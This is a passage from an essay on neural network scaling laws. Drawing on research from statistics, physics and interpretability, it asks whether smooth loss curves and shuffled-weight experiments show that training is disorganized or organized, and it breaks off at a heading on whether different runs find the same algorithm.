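A scaling law relates loss to computing power (or to weights and text) and contains no dates, so a sudden break in a graph like OpenAI's can occur without the law failing. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, and with weights and text in the best proportion, the loss above the floor is proportional to *C*^(−0.178), so ten times as much computing power reduces it by about a third. If a company whose loss is 0.30 above the floor keeps its computing power constant for two years and then increases it tenfold in six months, its loss stays the same for two years and then drops by 0.10. The drop appears as a sharp break on a graph of loss by date, but every model lies on the same scaling curve.

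The break does count against the simpler assumption that computing power grows at a steady rate while the recipe stays the same. Under that assumption, the loss should fall more slowly each year. If computing power triples every year, a loss that starts 0.30 above the floor falls by 0.053 in the first year and 0.044 in the second. A faster decline therefore means that computing power grew faster than before, the recipe improved, or the measurement changed.

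Plotting loss against computing power would help to separate these explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see OpenAI's plot with training operations on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the curve for the earlier recipe, OpenAI simply used more computing power, but if they lie below it and the measurement is sound, the recipe improved.

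The choice of axis greatly affects forecasts of future models. A developer about to start a run knows its recipe and budget, and can first train small models with the same recipe. An outsider forecasting the loss a year ahead has to guess how much computing power the developer will buy, how much of it will go to pretraining, and what its researchers will discover. Starting from a loss of 0.76, the slope from before February 2026 gives about 0.74 a year later, and the newer slope gives about 0.60. The difference is larger than the decline METR's first line shows over the four years up to the break.

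Neither straight line can continue indefinitely. If it fell by 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in less than five years, which is impossible because the loss on code, as on any other text, has a floor above zero. In Hayek's terms, the outsider mostly lacks facts, since the company knows its budget and recipe even if it doesn't publish them, but the company doesn't know next year's discoveries either.

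## Does smooth loss show that training is disorganized?

Developers can forecast the loss without tracking any single weight, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking any single molecule. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) compared its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature regardless of the details of the molecules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) observed that the quantities in the field that follow laws most closely are usually aggregates over many weights and samples. Whether these observations show that training is disorganized in Weaver's sense depends on what "smooth" means and on what makes the loss smooth.

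### What is smooth about the loss

People who call the loss smooth may mean that a measurement of one model's loss contains little noise, that runs with different random seeds end at nearly the same loss, or that the loss follows a regular curve as models grow. Averaging over a large test set explains only the low measurement noise.

The insurer's arithmetic gives the size of that noise. If the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation σ, their average over *n* tokens has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Suppose σ is 3, a rough guess for a language model. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on about 10 million tokens, which would give an error of about 0.001. OpenAI set aside 660 million tokens in 2020, which would give about 0.0001. Tokens from one document aren't independent, since a model that gets the topic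 wrong will do badly on many of them. But even if only one token in a hundred counted as independent, the error on OpenAI's test set would be about 0.001.

Variation between seeds is much larger. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts it at roughly 0.02, and a bigger test set would not reduce it, because it arises during training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) makes the same point about runs measured on 1.1 billion tokens. There, five runs of a model with 111 million weights ended at very similar losses, except at the highest constant learning rate, where the loss sometimes jumped during training and did not recover. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that their runs developed very consistently, apart from a few outliers.

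This agreement between seeds is hard to interpret. A network has so many weights that chance differences between them may cancel out, and that would be a sign of disorder. According to Simon and colleagues, many theorists see practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, although nobody has proved it. But runs that differ only in their seed share an architecture and a body of text, and they may agree because they learn the same things from it. Comparing the scatter between seeds at different network sizes would help separate these possibilities. If the weights behaved independently, the scatter would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. The runs of van der Wal and colleagues cover a 29-fold range of sizes, so the largest networks should then show about a fifth of the scatter of the smallest. A slower decline would point to a common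 cause.

The curve across scales needs a different explanation, because averaging over test tokens makes each point precise but doesn't determine where the next one lies. A large school can calculate its average exam mark very precisely every year, and the average can still jump around from year to year. In OpenAI's 2020 results, each doubling of the number of weights cut the loss by about 5 percent, or 0.15 at a loss of 3. That drop is over a hundred times the measurement error, even on the pessimistic assumption, so the regular spacing of these steps is a real property of trained networks.

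Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. But there are several candidate explanations, and one can ask of each whether the curve would come from independent fluctuations that cancel out or from structure in the data or the network.

### Averaging and resolution

In one situation, disorder is clearly the cause of smooth loss. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) considers a small network that learns from a very large data set. The data are a random sample, so the loss on them differs slightly from the loss on all possible data, typically by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*D*, where *D* is the number of examples. The resulting error in the trained weights also shrinks as 1/√*D*. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of a small error in the weights, so the extra loss shrinks as 1/*D*.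 Similar reasoning applies to a very wide network with few training examples, with width in place of *D*.

Bahri and colleagues call this the variance-limited regime. The exponent is 1 for any reasonably smooth loss, whatever the data and the architecture, and their experiments on several kinds of network agreed closely with this prediction. This is an almost pure case of Weaver's disorganized complexity, since the law comes from random errors cancelling and doesn't depend on the details of the system.

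The loss of large language models falls much more slowly. The corrected Chinchilla exponents are about 0.35 for weights and 0.37 for text. Bahri and colleagues explain exponents below 1 with what they call a resolution-limited regime. They assume that the data lie on a *d*-dimensional surface, which the network divides into patches, making a separate prediction for each. Halving the width of the patches requires 2^*d* times as many patches, and so 2^*d* times as many weights or examples. The loss then falls as a power law with an exponent of roughly 4/*d*. The exponents matched this prediction well when the researchers used one network to generate data for another, which let them choose *d*. The match was less clear for standard collections of images. They regard this regime as closer to how developers train networks in practice.

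In this regime the exponent comes from the shape of the data. Adding random noise to the images changed the exponent, but merging the image categories into broader ones did not. But structure in the data is different from organization in the network. If a network makes a separate prediction in each patch, the whole is close to the sum of its parts, so it would have very little organization by Wimsatt's conditions.

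The argument is also harder to apply to text. An exponent of 0.35 would imply a surface with about 11 dimensions, but Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface to lie on.

Both regimes can occur in one system. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) analyzes simple models in which the exponent for the scarce resource (data or parameters) depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports such a pair for networks that learn from molecules: about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data. One part of a smooth curve can therefore come from averaging and another part from the structure of the data.

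### Many small jumps

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why the overall loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. They suggest that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy.

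Their quantization model assumes that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, that networks acquire quanta in order of how often they are useful, and that these frequencies follow a power law, with the share of tokens that depend on quantum number *k* proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)). If a missing quantum always adds the same amount to the loss on the tokens that depend on it, a network with the first *n* quanta has an extra loss proportional to *n*^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, so this extra loss follows a power law in size with exponent α.

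For example, suppose α is 1 and a missing quantum adds 1 to the loss on each token that depends on it. Then 61 percent of tokens depend on the most common quantum, 15 percent on the next, and 0.006 percent on the hundredth.

| Quanta learned | Extra loss that remains | Share of it that the next quantum removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 8.7 percent |
| 20 | 0.030 | 4.6 percent |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0 percent |
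| 200 | 0.0030 | 0.5 percent |

Every gain is all or nothing, but after the first hundred quanta, each one removes less than 1 percent of what is left, which is too little to see on a chart. Doubling the number of quanta halves the extra loss. (The exponents for language are well below 1, so the real curve is much flatter.)

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits, out of a hundred, was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly, at a different time for each one, but the average loss over all 500 fell along a smooth power law.

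Life insurance payouts and the loss curve both add up many abrupt events, deaths in one case and new skills in the other, but they are regular for different reasons. An insurer relies on customers dying independently, so that good and bad luck cancel. The table above involves no luck, because the model learns the quanta in a fixed order, and the curve follows a power law only because the quanta's frequencies do. If each quantum were half as common as the one before it, the same abrupt gains would add up to an exponential curve. The loss curve is more like the insurer's mortality table, which lists the death rate at every age. Having many customers makes each entry reliable, but doesn't explain why the rate rises with age the way it does.

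Luck does matter in one part of the model. A network learns a quantum only after training on enough examples of it, and the number in a random sample varies. If one example were enough, as in an earlier model by Marcus Hutter, the curve would vary a good deal between data sets. Requiring many examples removes most of this variation.

Whether the model describes a disorganized system depends on what counts as its parts. If the parts are the quanta, the network is nearly aggregative in Wimsatt's sense, because the loss is a weighted sum in which each quantum's effect is independent of the others. But each quantum is supposed to be an indivisible computational module, and the weights inside it presumably have to work together. Hayek allowed for this kind of case when he exempted populations of complex structures from his complaint about statistics.

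The evidence for quanta in real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of open networks of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The quanta model can accommodate this if most tokens depend on several quanta. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

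They also looked for the quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly they affected the gradient. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24 (with an uncertainty of at least 0.2), against a predicted −1.08. The prediction is doubtful because it came from a fit without a floor. When Barkeshli and colleagues included a floor, the exponent for the same family of models changed by nearly a factor of two. The quantization model also implies that if the exponent for weights is α, the exponent for text should be α/(α + 1). An α of 0.35 gives 0.26, whereas the Chinchilla fit gives 0.37.

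The assumption that skills are independent is also questionable. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to make rapid progress on the rare task as soon as it had finished the common one, so the rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long. The researchers think tasks compete for the network's weights, and that the common task dominates the updates until the network has learned it. They saw a similar sequence when one task combined two others. Their simplified models of this process also produce power laws, so a smooth total loss doesn't require skills that develop independently.

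*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds another kind of dependence. Repeated passes over the same text supply no new rare skills, so the number of quanta depends jointly on the number of weights and the amount of unique text. The benefit of a larger network therefore depends on the amount of unique text, whereas the Chinchilla formula has separate terms for network size and data.

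### Overlapping directions

Another explanation is based on how a language model represents tokens. Each token is represented as a direction in a space with *m* dimensions, where *m* is the network's width. The vocabulary may contain more than fifty thousand tokens, but the space has a few thousand dimensions at most, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. They overlap, which causes small errors. Researchers call this crowding superposition.

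Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference between features in superposition accounts for much of the scaling with model size. When there are many more feature directions than dimensions, the average squared overlap between directions is about 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, so doubling the width halves the interference. In their toy model, the loss also fell as about 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequency distributions. When they made the toy model represent only the most frequent features, it behaved like the quantization model, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

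They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, and found that the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The Chinchilla law implies a similar exponent of 0.88, given that the number of weights in those models grew roughly as the width to the power of 2.5.

The overlaps could reflect either order or disorder. Suppose there are 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. If the directions are random, their average squared overlap is 0.00100. A careful arrangement can lower it to 0.00098, the minimum that geometry allows. In 2,000 dimensions the two figures are 0.00050 and 0.00048. The average therefore shrinks with dimension in almost the same way whether the directions are random or ideally packed. In the toy model, the directions of the most strongly represented features ended up much closer to an ideal packing than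 the random directions the network started with. Liu and colleagues had to examine the directions themselves to find this, because the exponent would not have revealed it.

An exponent near 1 for width also matches Bahri and colleagues' prediction for the variance-limited regime. But that regime applies to networks whose width far exceeds the number of training examples. Language models have far more training examples than width, so the similar exponents probably have different causes. In general, the shape of a curve is not enough to identify its cause.

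The superposition account is incomplete. The toy model leaves out the layers that process the text, and it doesn't explain how loss falls with more data. Liu and colleagues expect the network's depth to matter more above about 70 billion weights.

### The statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponents relating loss to the amount of training text without fitting anything to the loss curves they wanted to predict. They measured two properties of text. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor as a reader sees more preceding tokens, and after *n* tokens the excess over that floor is proportional to *n*^(−γ). The correlation between two tokens at a distance *n* falls as *n*^(−β).

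In a sample of *P* tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√*P*. A network can learn to use a distant token only when the real correlation is larger than this noise. Setting *n*^(−β) equal to *P*^(−1/2) gives a usable context of about *P*^(1/(2β)) tokens. Inserting this into the formula for the uncertainty gives an extra loss proportional to

*P*^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. With these values, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times longer and cuts the extra loss by 35 percent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss curves of networks that the researchers trained from scratch.

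Disorder and structure enter this formula separately. The 1/√*P* is the insurer's square root and would be the same for any text. The exponents γ and β describe how words in a language relate to one another. Randomly shuffling all the tokens in the stories would preserve each word's frequency but remove the correlations, so a longer context would be of no use. By Hayek's scrambling test, the curve depends on organization in the text.

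The derivation also assumes that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is available, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this. Their experiments covered usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than a hundred thousand. It is an open question whether the formula holds at that scale.

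Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, uses a chain of theorems to connect the loss to older regularities in language. The chain starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It leads to Heaps' law on how vocabulary grows with text length, then to Hilberg's hypothesis about long-range dependence in language, and finally to neural scaling. Dębowski concludes that scaling may come from the statistical structure of the data, and not only from a particular architecture or optimizer.

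Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss can follow a power law even when nothing in the data does. They made a graph of about 8,000 points, connected at random by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping at random from point to point along the links. They then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next step. Its loss followed a power law in both the number of weights and the amount of data, although the sequences contained no power law.

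The exponent for model size fell as the training data became more like language. It was about 0.98 for sequences that reproduced only how often one token follows another in real text, 0.55 for text from a one-layer language model, about 0.50 for text from a two-layer model, and about 0.5 for real web text. The structure of the data therefore affects how steep the curve is, but a smooth curve appeared even for a random graph.

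The random graph also shows how little the loss curve can reveal about what a network has learned. The curve depends on the statistics of the links, so another random graph with the same number of points and links should give nearly the same curve. But a network trained on one graph would do badly on the other, because it has learned which particular points are connected.

### Regular averages without disorder

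Weaver's balls rolling in a row show that a system can have regular averages without independent, erratic parts. Organized systems often have such averages, so smooth loss is not good evidence that training is disorganized.

In a famous example from biology, the physiologist Max Kleiber found in 1932 that the energy an animal uses at rest grows roughly as its body mass to the power of three quarters. An animal that weighs 10,000 times as much as another needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. Kleiber's law holds approximately from mice to elephants, though biologists dispute the exact exponent and some species deviate from it substantially.

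This curve is smooth even though the animals it describes are organized. Weaver took living things as his main case of organized complexity, and a well-known explanation of Kleiber's law relies on their organization. Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed in 1997 that the law's exponent follows from the way blood vessels and other supply networks branch to reach every part of the body. If they are right, the curve is smooth because large and small animals are organized in a similar way. The loss of neural networks could be smooth for a similar reason, since a scaling law holds only for models that share a recipe.

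A magnet is an example with much simpler parts. Each atom behaves like a tiny magnet and tends to line up with its neighbors. Heating disturbs the alignment, which disappears at a critical temperature. Close to that temperature, each atom affects its neighbors, they affect theirs, and the influence spreads over distances much greater than the spacing between atoms. The atoms are far from independent, and fluctuations shrink more slowly with their number than the insurer's square-root rule predicts. Yet as the magnet warms toward the critical temperature, its magnetization falls as a power of the remaining temperature difference. In some magnets the exponent is about 0.33, and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapor shrinks with the same exponent near their critical point.

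Physicists call this agreement between very different materials universality. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) compares neural scaling laws to these critical phenomena, but notes that the numerical universality is less striking in networks. The magnet is also a weaker counterexample than the elephant, because its atoms are all alike and interact in the same way, unlike the parts of a cell. The magnet shows that simple laws can hold without independence, but not that they can hold for everything Weaver called organized.

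### Weaver's category as a way of sorting questions

A defender of the disorganized reading can reply that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of Weaver, who sorted problems by the methods that solve them. Life insurance was one of his main examples of disorganized complexity, even though its customers are living bodies, as organized as anything he discussed. The nature of the parts doesn't matter when the question is only about their average. On this view, if developers can forecast the loss without knowing how the weights fit together, the loss is a problem for statistics, whether the curve comes from quanta, overlapping directions or correlations in text.

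I think this reply is right about Weaver, and it defeats any objection that merely points to structure inside the network.

 

An insurer predicts next year's deaths among people like those already in its records, while a developer predicts the loss of a model larger than any in the sample. That is more like using deaths before age 60 to predict the death rate at 90. Large numbers don't justify this extrapolation, which works only if the curve keeps its shape.

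A scaling law also relates the loss to just two quantities, the number of weights and the amount of text. It therefore resembles one of Weaver's problems of simplicity, such as how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume. Robert Boyle published that relation in 1662, about two centuries before physicists worked out in detail how it follows from the disorderly motion of molecules. Scaling laws are also regular but not yet explained in detail, and their explanation may turn out to be disorder in some cases and structure in others.

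If the category depends on the question, as this reply holds, then classifying the loss as disorganized doesn't settle how to classify other questions about the same network. Simon and colleagues hope for a physics of learning that describes coarse averages, alongside a biology of learning that studies the mechanisms inside trained networks. The claim that training as a whole is disorganized is also about the parts, and smooth loss is weak evidence for it.

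## Do a network's weights become organized during training?

Researchers can read every weight in a network before, during and after training, which nobody can do with the molecules of a gas. They can therefore examine the weights directly instead of guessing about them from the loss. Before training, the weights are disorganized, because the setup program draws each one at random, independently of the others.

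### The untrained network

The units in a network's layers are called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose the layer below has *N* neurons with outputs *xⱼ*. The next neuron computes

*z* = Σ *Wⱼxⱼ*

where each weight *Wⱼ* is a random draw with mean zero and variance 2/*N*. Each term is as likely to be positive as negative, and no single term matters much. By the central limit theorem, the sum then follows a bell curve when *N* is large. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, carried this argument through a deep network one layer at a time. Given the statistics of one layer, a fixed formula supplies those of the next.

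For example, take two inputs and let ρ be the correlation between a neuron's sums for one input and for the other. With ReLU and the variance above, the correlation in the next layer is

ρ′ = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π

The correlation between two unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers. Nobody can predict what a particular neuron will compute, but every very wide network with these settings gives nearly the same correlations, and the deviations shrink as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the network's width.

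A randomly initialized network has disorganized complexity in Weaver's full sense, and it also passes the scrambling test. Shuffling the weights within a layer gives another, equally likely set of random draws, so the network computes a different random function with the same statistics. The loss stays near the value for uniform guessing.

### Lazy and rich training

How far a network's weights move during training depends on how its output is scaled. Take a network whose output is a sum over *N* hidden neurons, each multiplied by a weight of size about 1, with the whole sum divided by √*N*. If *N* is 10,000, moving every weight by 0.01 in whichever direction helps changes the output by about 1, because 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. Moving them equally far in random directions would change it by only about 0.01, since most of the changes cancel. The network can therefore learn a great deal while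 each weight hardly moves and the hidden neurons respond to inputs almost exactly as they did before training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*.

When the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the output is nearly a linear function of their movement:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The important quantity is then the kernel, *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on one example, *x*′, changes the output for another, *x*. If *K*(*x*′, *x*′) is 1 and *K*(*x*, *x*′) is 0.5, a step on *x*′ that raises its output by 0.1 also raises the output for *x* by 0.05.

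The kernel of a narrow network depends on its random starting weights and changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that at infinite width the kernel depends only on the architecture and stays constant. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) traces the kernel's independence from the starting weights to the law of large numbers, which also keeps the insurance company in Weaver's example solvent. With a fixed kernel, one can calculate the trained network's predictions without training it. Each prediction is a weighted combination of the training answers, and the weighting comes from the kernel, a measure of similarity that the training data did not change.

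If we divide the sum by *N* instead of √*N*, moving each of the 10,000 weights by 0.01 changes the output by only 0.01. To change the output by 1, the weights have to move by about 1, which is about their initial size. The hidden neurons then start responding to different things, and researchers call this rich training, or feature learning. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 hidden neurons that learns to imitate a network of three. When they scaled the larger network's output down, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they scaled the output up, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved.

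Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that for a broad family of ways to scale a network, any infinite-width limit in which training is stable and has some effect is either lazy or rich, but not both. They computed both limits for a program that learns a position in space for each word. The positions of American cities and states were essentially random in the lazy limit, while the cities separated from the states in the rich limit.

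### Which one large models resemble

Large models are much closer to the rich limit. Chizat and colleagues found that image networks performed worse when forced into lazy training, sometimes no better than classical linear methods. According to Simon and colleagues, the lazy theory tends to overestimate how much data a network needs, because real networks learn useful features that let them learn from less data. Fine-tuning may be an exception, since Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it is close to linear. If so, pretraining builds most of the features and fine-tuning adjusts how the model uses them.

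Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) made the best direct comparison in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of increasing width, scaled for feature learning, and checked when further widening stopped making a difference. On an easy image task, a width of 128 was enough throughout training. One pass through a collection of Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000, within the range of real language models (GPT-3, from 2020, had a width of 12,288). Networks that were wide enough agreed in their loss, predictions on single examples and internal patterns. On harder tasks, the narrower networks fell behind later in training, so a real model follows the infinite-width limit for a while and then departs from it.

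Vyas and colleagues also found that the variance of a network's output between random seeds shrank in inverse proportion to the network's width. This matches the insurer's rule if neurons take the place of customers. The rule fits weights less well, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. If the weights were the independent elements, the variance should then fall to a quarter, but it falls only to a half.

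But most of the benefit of width didn't come from averaging out luck. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the random variation between them, yet the average still did worse than one wide network. Unlike an insurer's small offices, which can do as well as one large office by pooling their records, small networks can't be pooled to match a large one, because each lacks something that the large one has learned.

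A wide network can be disorganized if we treat single neurons as its parts, but organized if we treat the kinds of neuron that training produces as its parts. Yang and Hu show that at large width the neurons in a layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution throughout training, including in the rich limit. Training shapes that distribution. Similarly, a town could assign each resident a trade by lottery, with the odds set to produce enough bakers, millers and farmers. The town would still work only because bakers use what millers produce, so losing the whole trade of baking would matter even though losing one baker hardly would.

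### Scrambling trained weights

The scrambling test has to move single weights, because moving whole neurons along with their connections only relabels them. *Weights Shuffling for Improving DPSGD in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that this relabeling doesn't change how the network trains. A layer of 4,096 neurons can be relabeled in about 10^13,020 ways.

*Ising models of deep neural networks* (Stosic, Stosic and Stosic, 2022) did this to several trained networks, swapping a share of the weights with others chosen at random from anywhere in the network. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it reports the rise in perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia text. The last column converts this to the loss.

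| Weights shuffled | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.003 |
| 10 percent | 3.1 percent | 0.03 |
| 20 percent | 31 percent | 0.27 |
| 50 percent | 9,808 percent | 4.6 |

Shuffling a few of the network's weights does little damage, but shuffling many ruins its performance. Shuffling 50 percent of them raised the loss more than a thousand times as much as shuffling 5 percent. If each misplaced weight did separate damage, the increase would have been only about ten times as large, so the errors compound. However, this shuffle also mixes weights from different layers, which can differ in their typical size. Part of the damage may therefore come from changing how often each value occurs in a layer, which Hayek's definition requires keeping fixed.

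A more controlled experiment shows that the arrangement of weights begins to matter early in training. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) used image networks with most of their weights removed, because the performance of such networks drops noticeably when something is wrong. They stopped training after 500 steps, when the full network had been through its training images little more than once. They then shuffled the remaining weights within each layer and resumed training. The networks ended up no better than if they had started again from their original random weights, so the values reached in those 500 steps gave no benefit without their positions.

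The size of the disturbance explains part of this result. Shuffling moves most weights a long way, and random noise of a similar size did similar harm. Across all the disturbances the researchers tried, the correlation between size and final accuracy was about −0.7. Some small disturbances still did a lot of damage, so they concluded that the amount of noise didn't fully explain the damage.

Pruning experiments strongly suggest that training makes a network depend on how its weights are arranged. Pruning deletes some of a network's connections, and a mask records which ones. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) shuffled the masks within each layer, so that each layer lost the same number of connections but in different places. Shuffling a mask chosen before training did no harm and sometimes helped. Singh and Liu (2021) found a likely reason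 in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*: shuffling barely changed the distribution of the remaining weights, and an untrained layer has no other structure to disrupt. Shuffling a mask taken from a trained network lowered its accuracy. For masks chosen during training, shuffling did more harm the later the mask was chosen.

These are small image networks from 2020. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (Aizpurua, Singh and Orús, 2026) reports the closest test on a modern language model. The researchers simplified the weights of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. In one matrix of 58.7 million weights, they sorted the values into 32 groups and gave every weight in a group the same value. The simplified model had a perplexity of 9.08. When they randomly reassigned the 32 values among the groups,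 the perplexity rose to 20.67, even though this changed only one of the model's 224 large matrices.

This test also did more than scramble the weights, because the groups differ in size and the new assignment made the spread of the weights about five times as large. When Aizpurua and colleagues drew 32 new values with about the right spread and assigned them in random order, the perplexity rose only to 9.76. When they sorted the new values first, so that the strongest connections stayed the strongest, it was 9.17. Much of the organization in this matrix is therefore in the relative strengths of the connections, and the exact values matter little. Early layers were more sensitive.

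### Patterns in the weight matrices

Scrambling reveals organization by destroying it. Random matrix theory offers a way to detect it while leaving the network alone. The weights between two layers form a matrix *W* with *N* rows and *M* columns, and the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W*/*N* measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If the entries are independent draws with variance σ² and the matrix is large, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that practically all the eigenvalues lie between

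σ²(1 − √(*M*/*N*))² and σ²(1 + √(*M*/*N*))²

For a square matrix with σ² = 1, the range is 0 to 4.

A faint pattern is enough to break this law. Suppose someone assigns a plus or minus sign to each row and column of a 4,096 by 4,096 random matrix, then adds 0.05 to every entry whose row and column signs match and subtracts 0.05 from the rest. The variance of the entries rises by only a quarter of one percent, which would be hard to see in a list of their values. But the largest eigenvalue jumps from about 4 to about 12, because the 16.8 million small changes reinforce one another. Shuffling the entries destroys the pattern and returns the eigenvalue to about 4.

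Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney applied this comparison to trained networks. As *Diffract* (2026) summarizes their work, a few eigenvalues typically move outside the random range during training, and in well-trained networks the whole distribution develops a heavy tail that follows a power law. Heavier tails indicate stronger correlations among the weights and tend to occur in better models. *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar departures from the random range in two of the matrices that control how a language model combines information from different tokens. These results are also evidence against lazy training, because in a wide lazy network the changes to the hidden weights would be too small to push eigenvalues out of the random range.

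However, a departure from randomness does not show that a layer is well trained. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) notes that even poorly trained layers rarely follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. A large eigenvalue also does not indicate what the pattern does, since the added signs in the example above produce one and would be useless.

Both kinds of evidence have a deeper limit, which is that they don't show whether the weights interact. A formula that predicts house prices from floor area and number of bathrooms also fails the scrambling test, since swapping its two coefficients produces nonsense. Yet each term contributes to the price independently of the other. Similarly, a lazily trained network's output is a sum of separate contributions from the weights' small movements, but shuffling the weights would still ruin it. Dependence on position violates one of Wimsatt's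 conditions for a mere aggregate. Weaver's interrelated variables violate another, which is that the parts must not help or hinder one another. Finding out whether weights help or hinder one another requires working out what they compute together.

### How small networks learn modular addition

The best-understood example is a small transformer that learned to add on a clock face, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 hours, trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, and tested it on the rest. The network memorized the training sums quickly but failed on the others for thousands of passes through the data. Then it learned them all rather suddenly, an effect called grokking.

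The researchers then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The first layer turns each number *a* into a position on a circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k*, the frequency, is how many times the circle goes round as *a* runs through all 113 values. The middle of the network combines the two positions using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

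sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The last layer gives every candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

One frequency would not be enough. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a whole turn. The most closely studied network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Adding all five scores with equal weight gives 5 for the correct answer and about 1.4 for this wrong one.

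The scrambling tests could not establish this kind of organization. How useful cos(*wa*) is to the network depends on what it is multiplied by, so the parts do help one another. The first layer must produce the frequencies that the last layer reads. Replacing the first layer with one from another successful run that uses different frequencies should make the network fail, even though each first layer works well in its own network. The researchers confirmed the algorithm by deleting parts of the computation. Removing the important frequencies ruined the answers, and removing everything else did no harm.

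They also found that the trigonometric circuit behind the sudden success grew steadily while the test results were still poor. The test loss fell sharply only when a standard penalty on large weights removed the weights the network had used for memorizing.

### Do different runs find the same algorithm?

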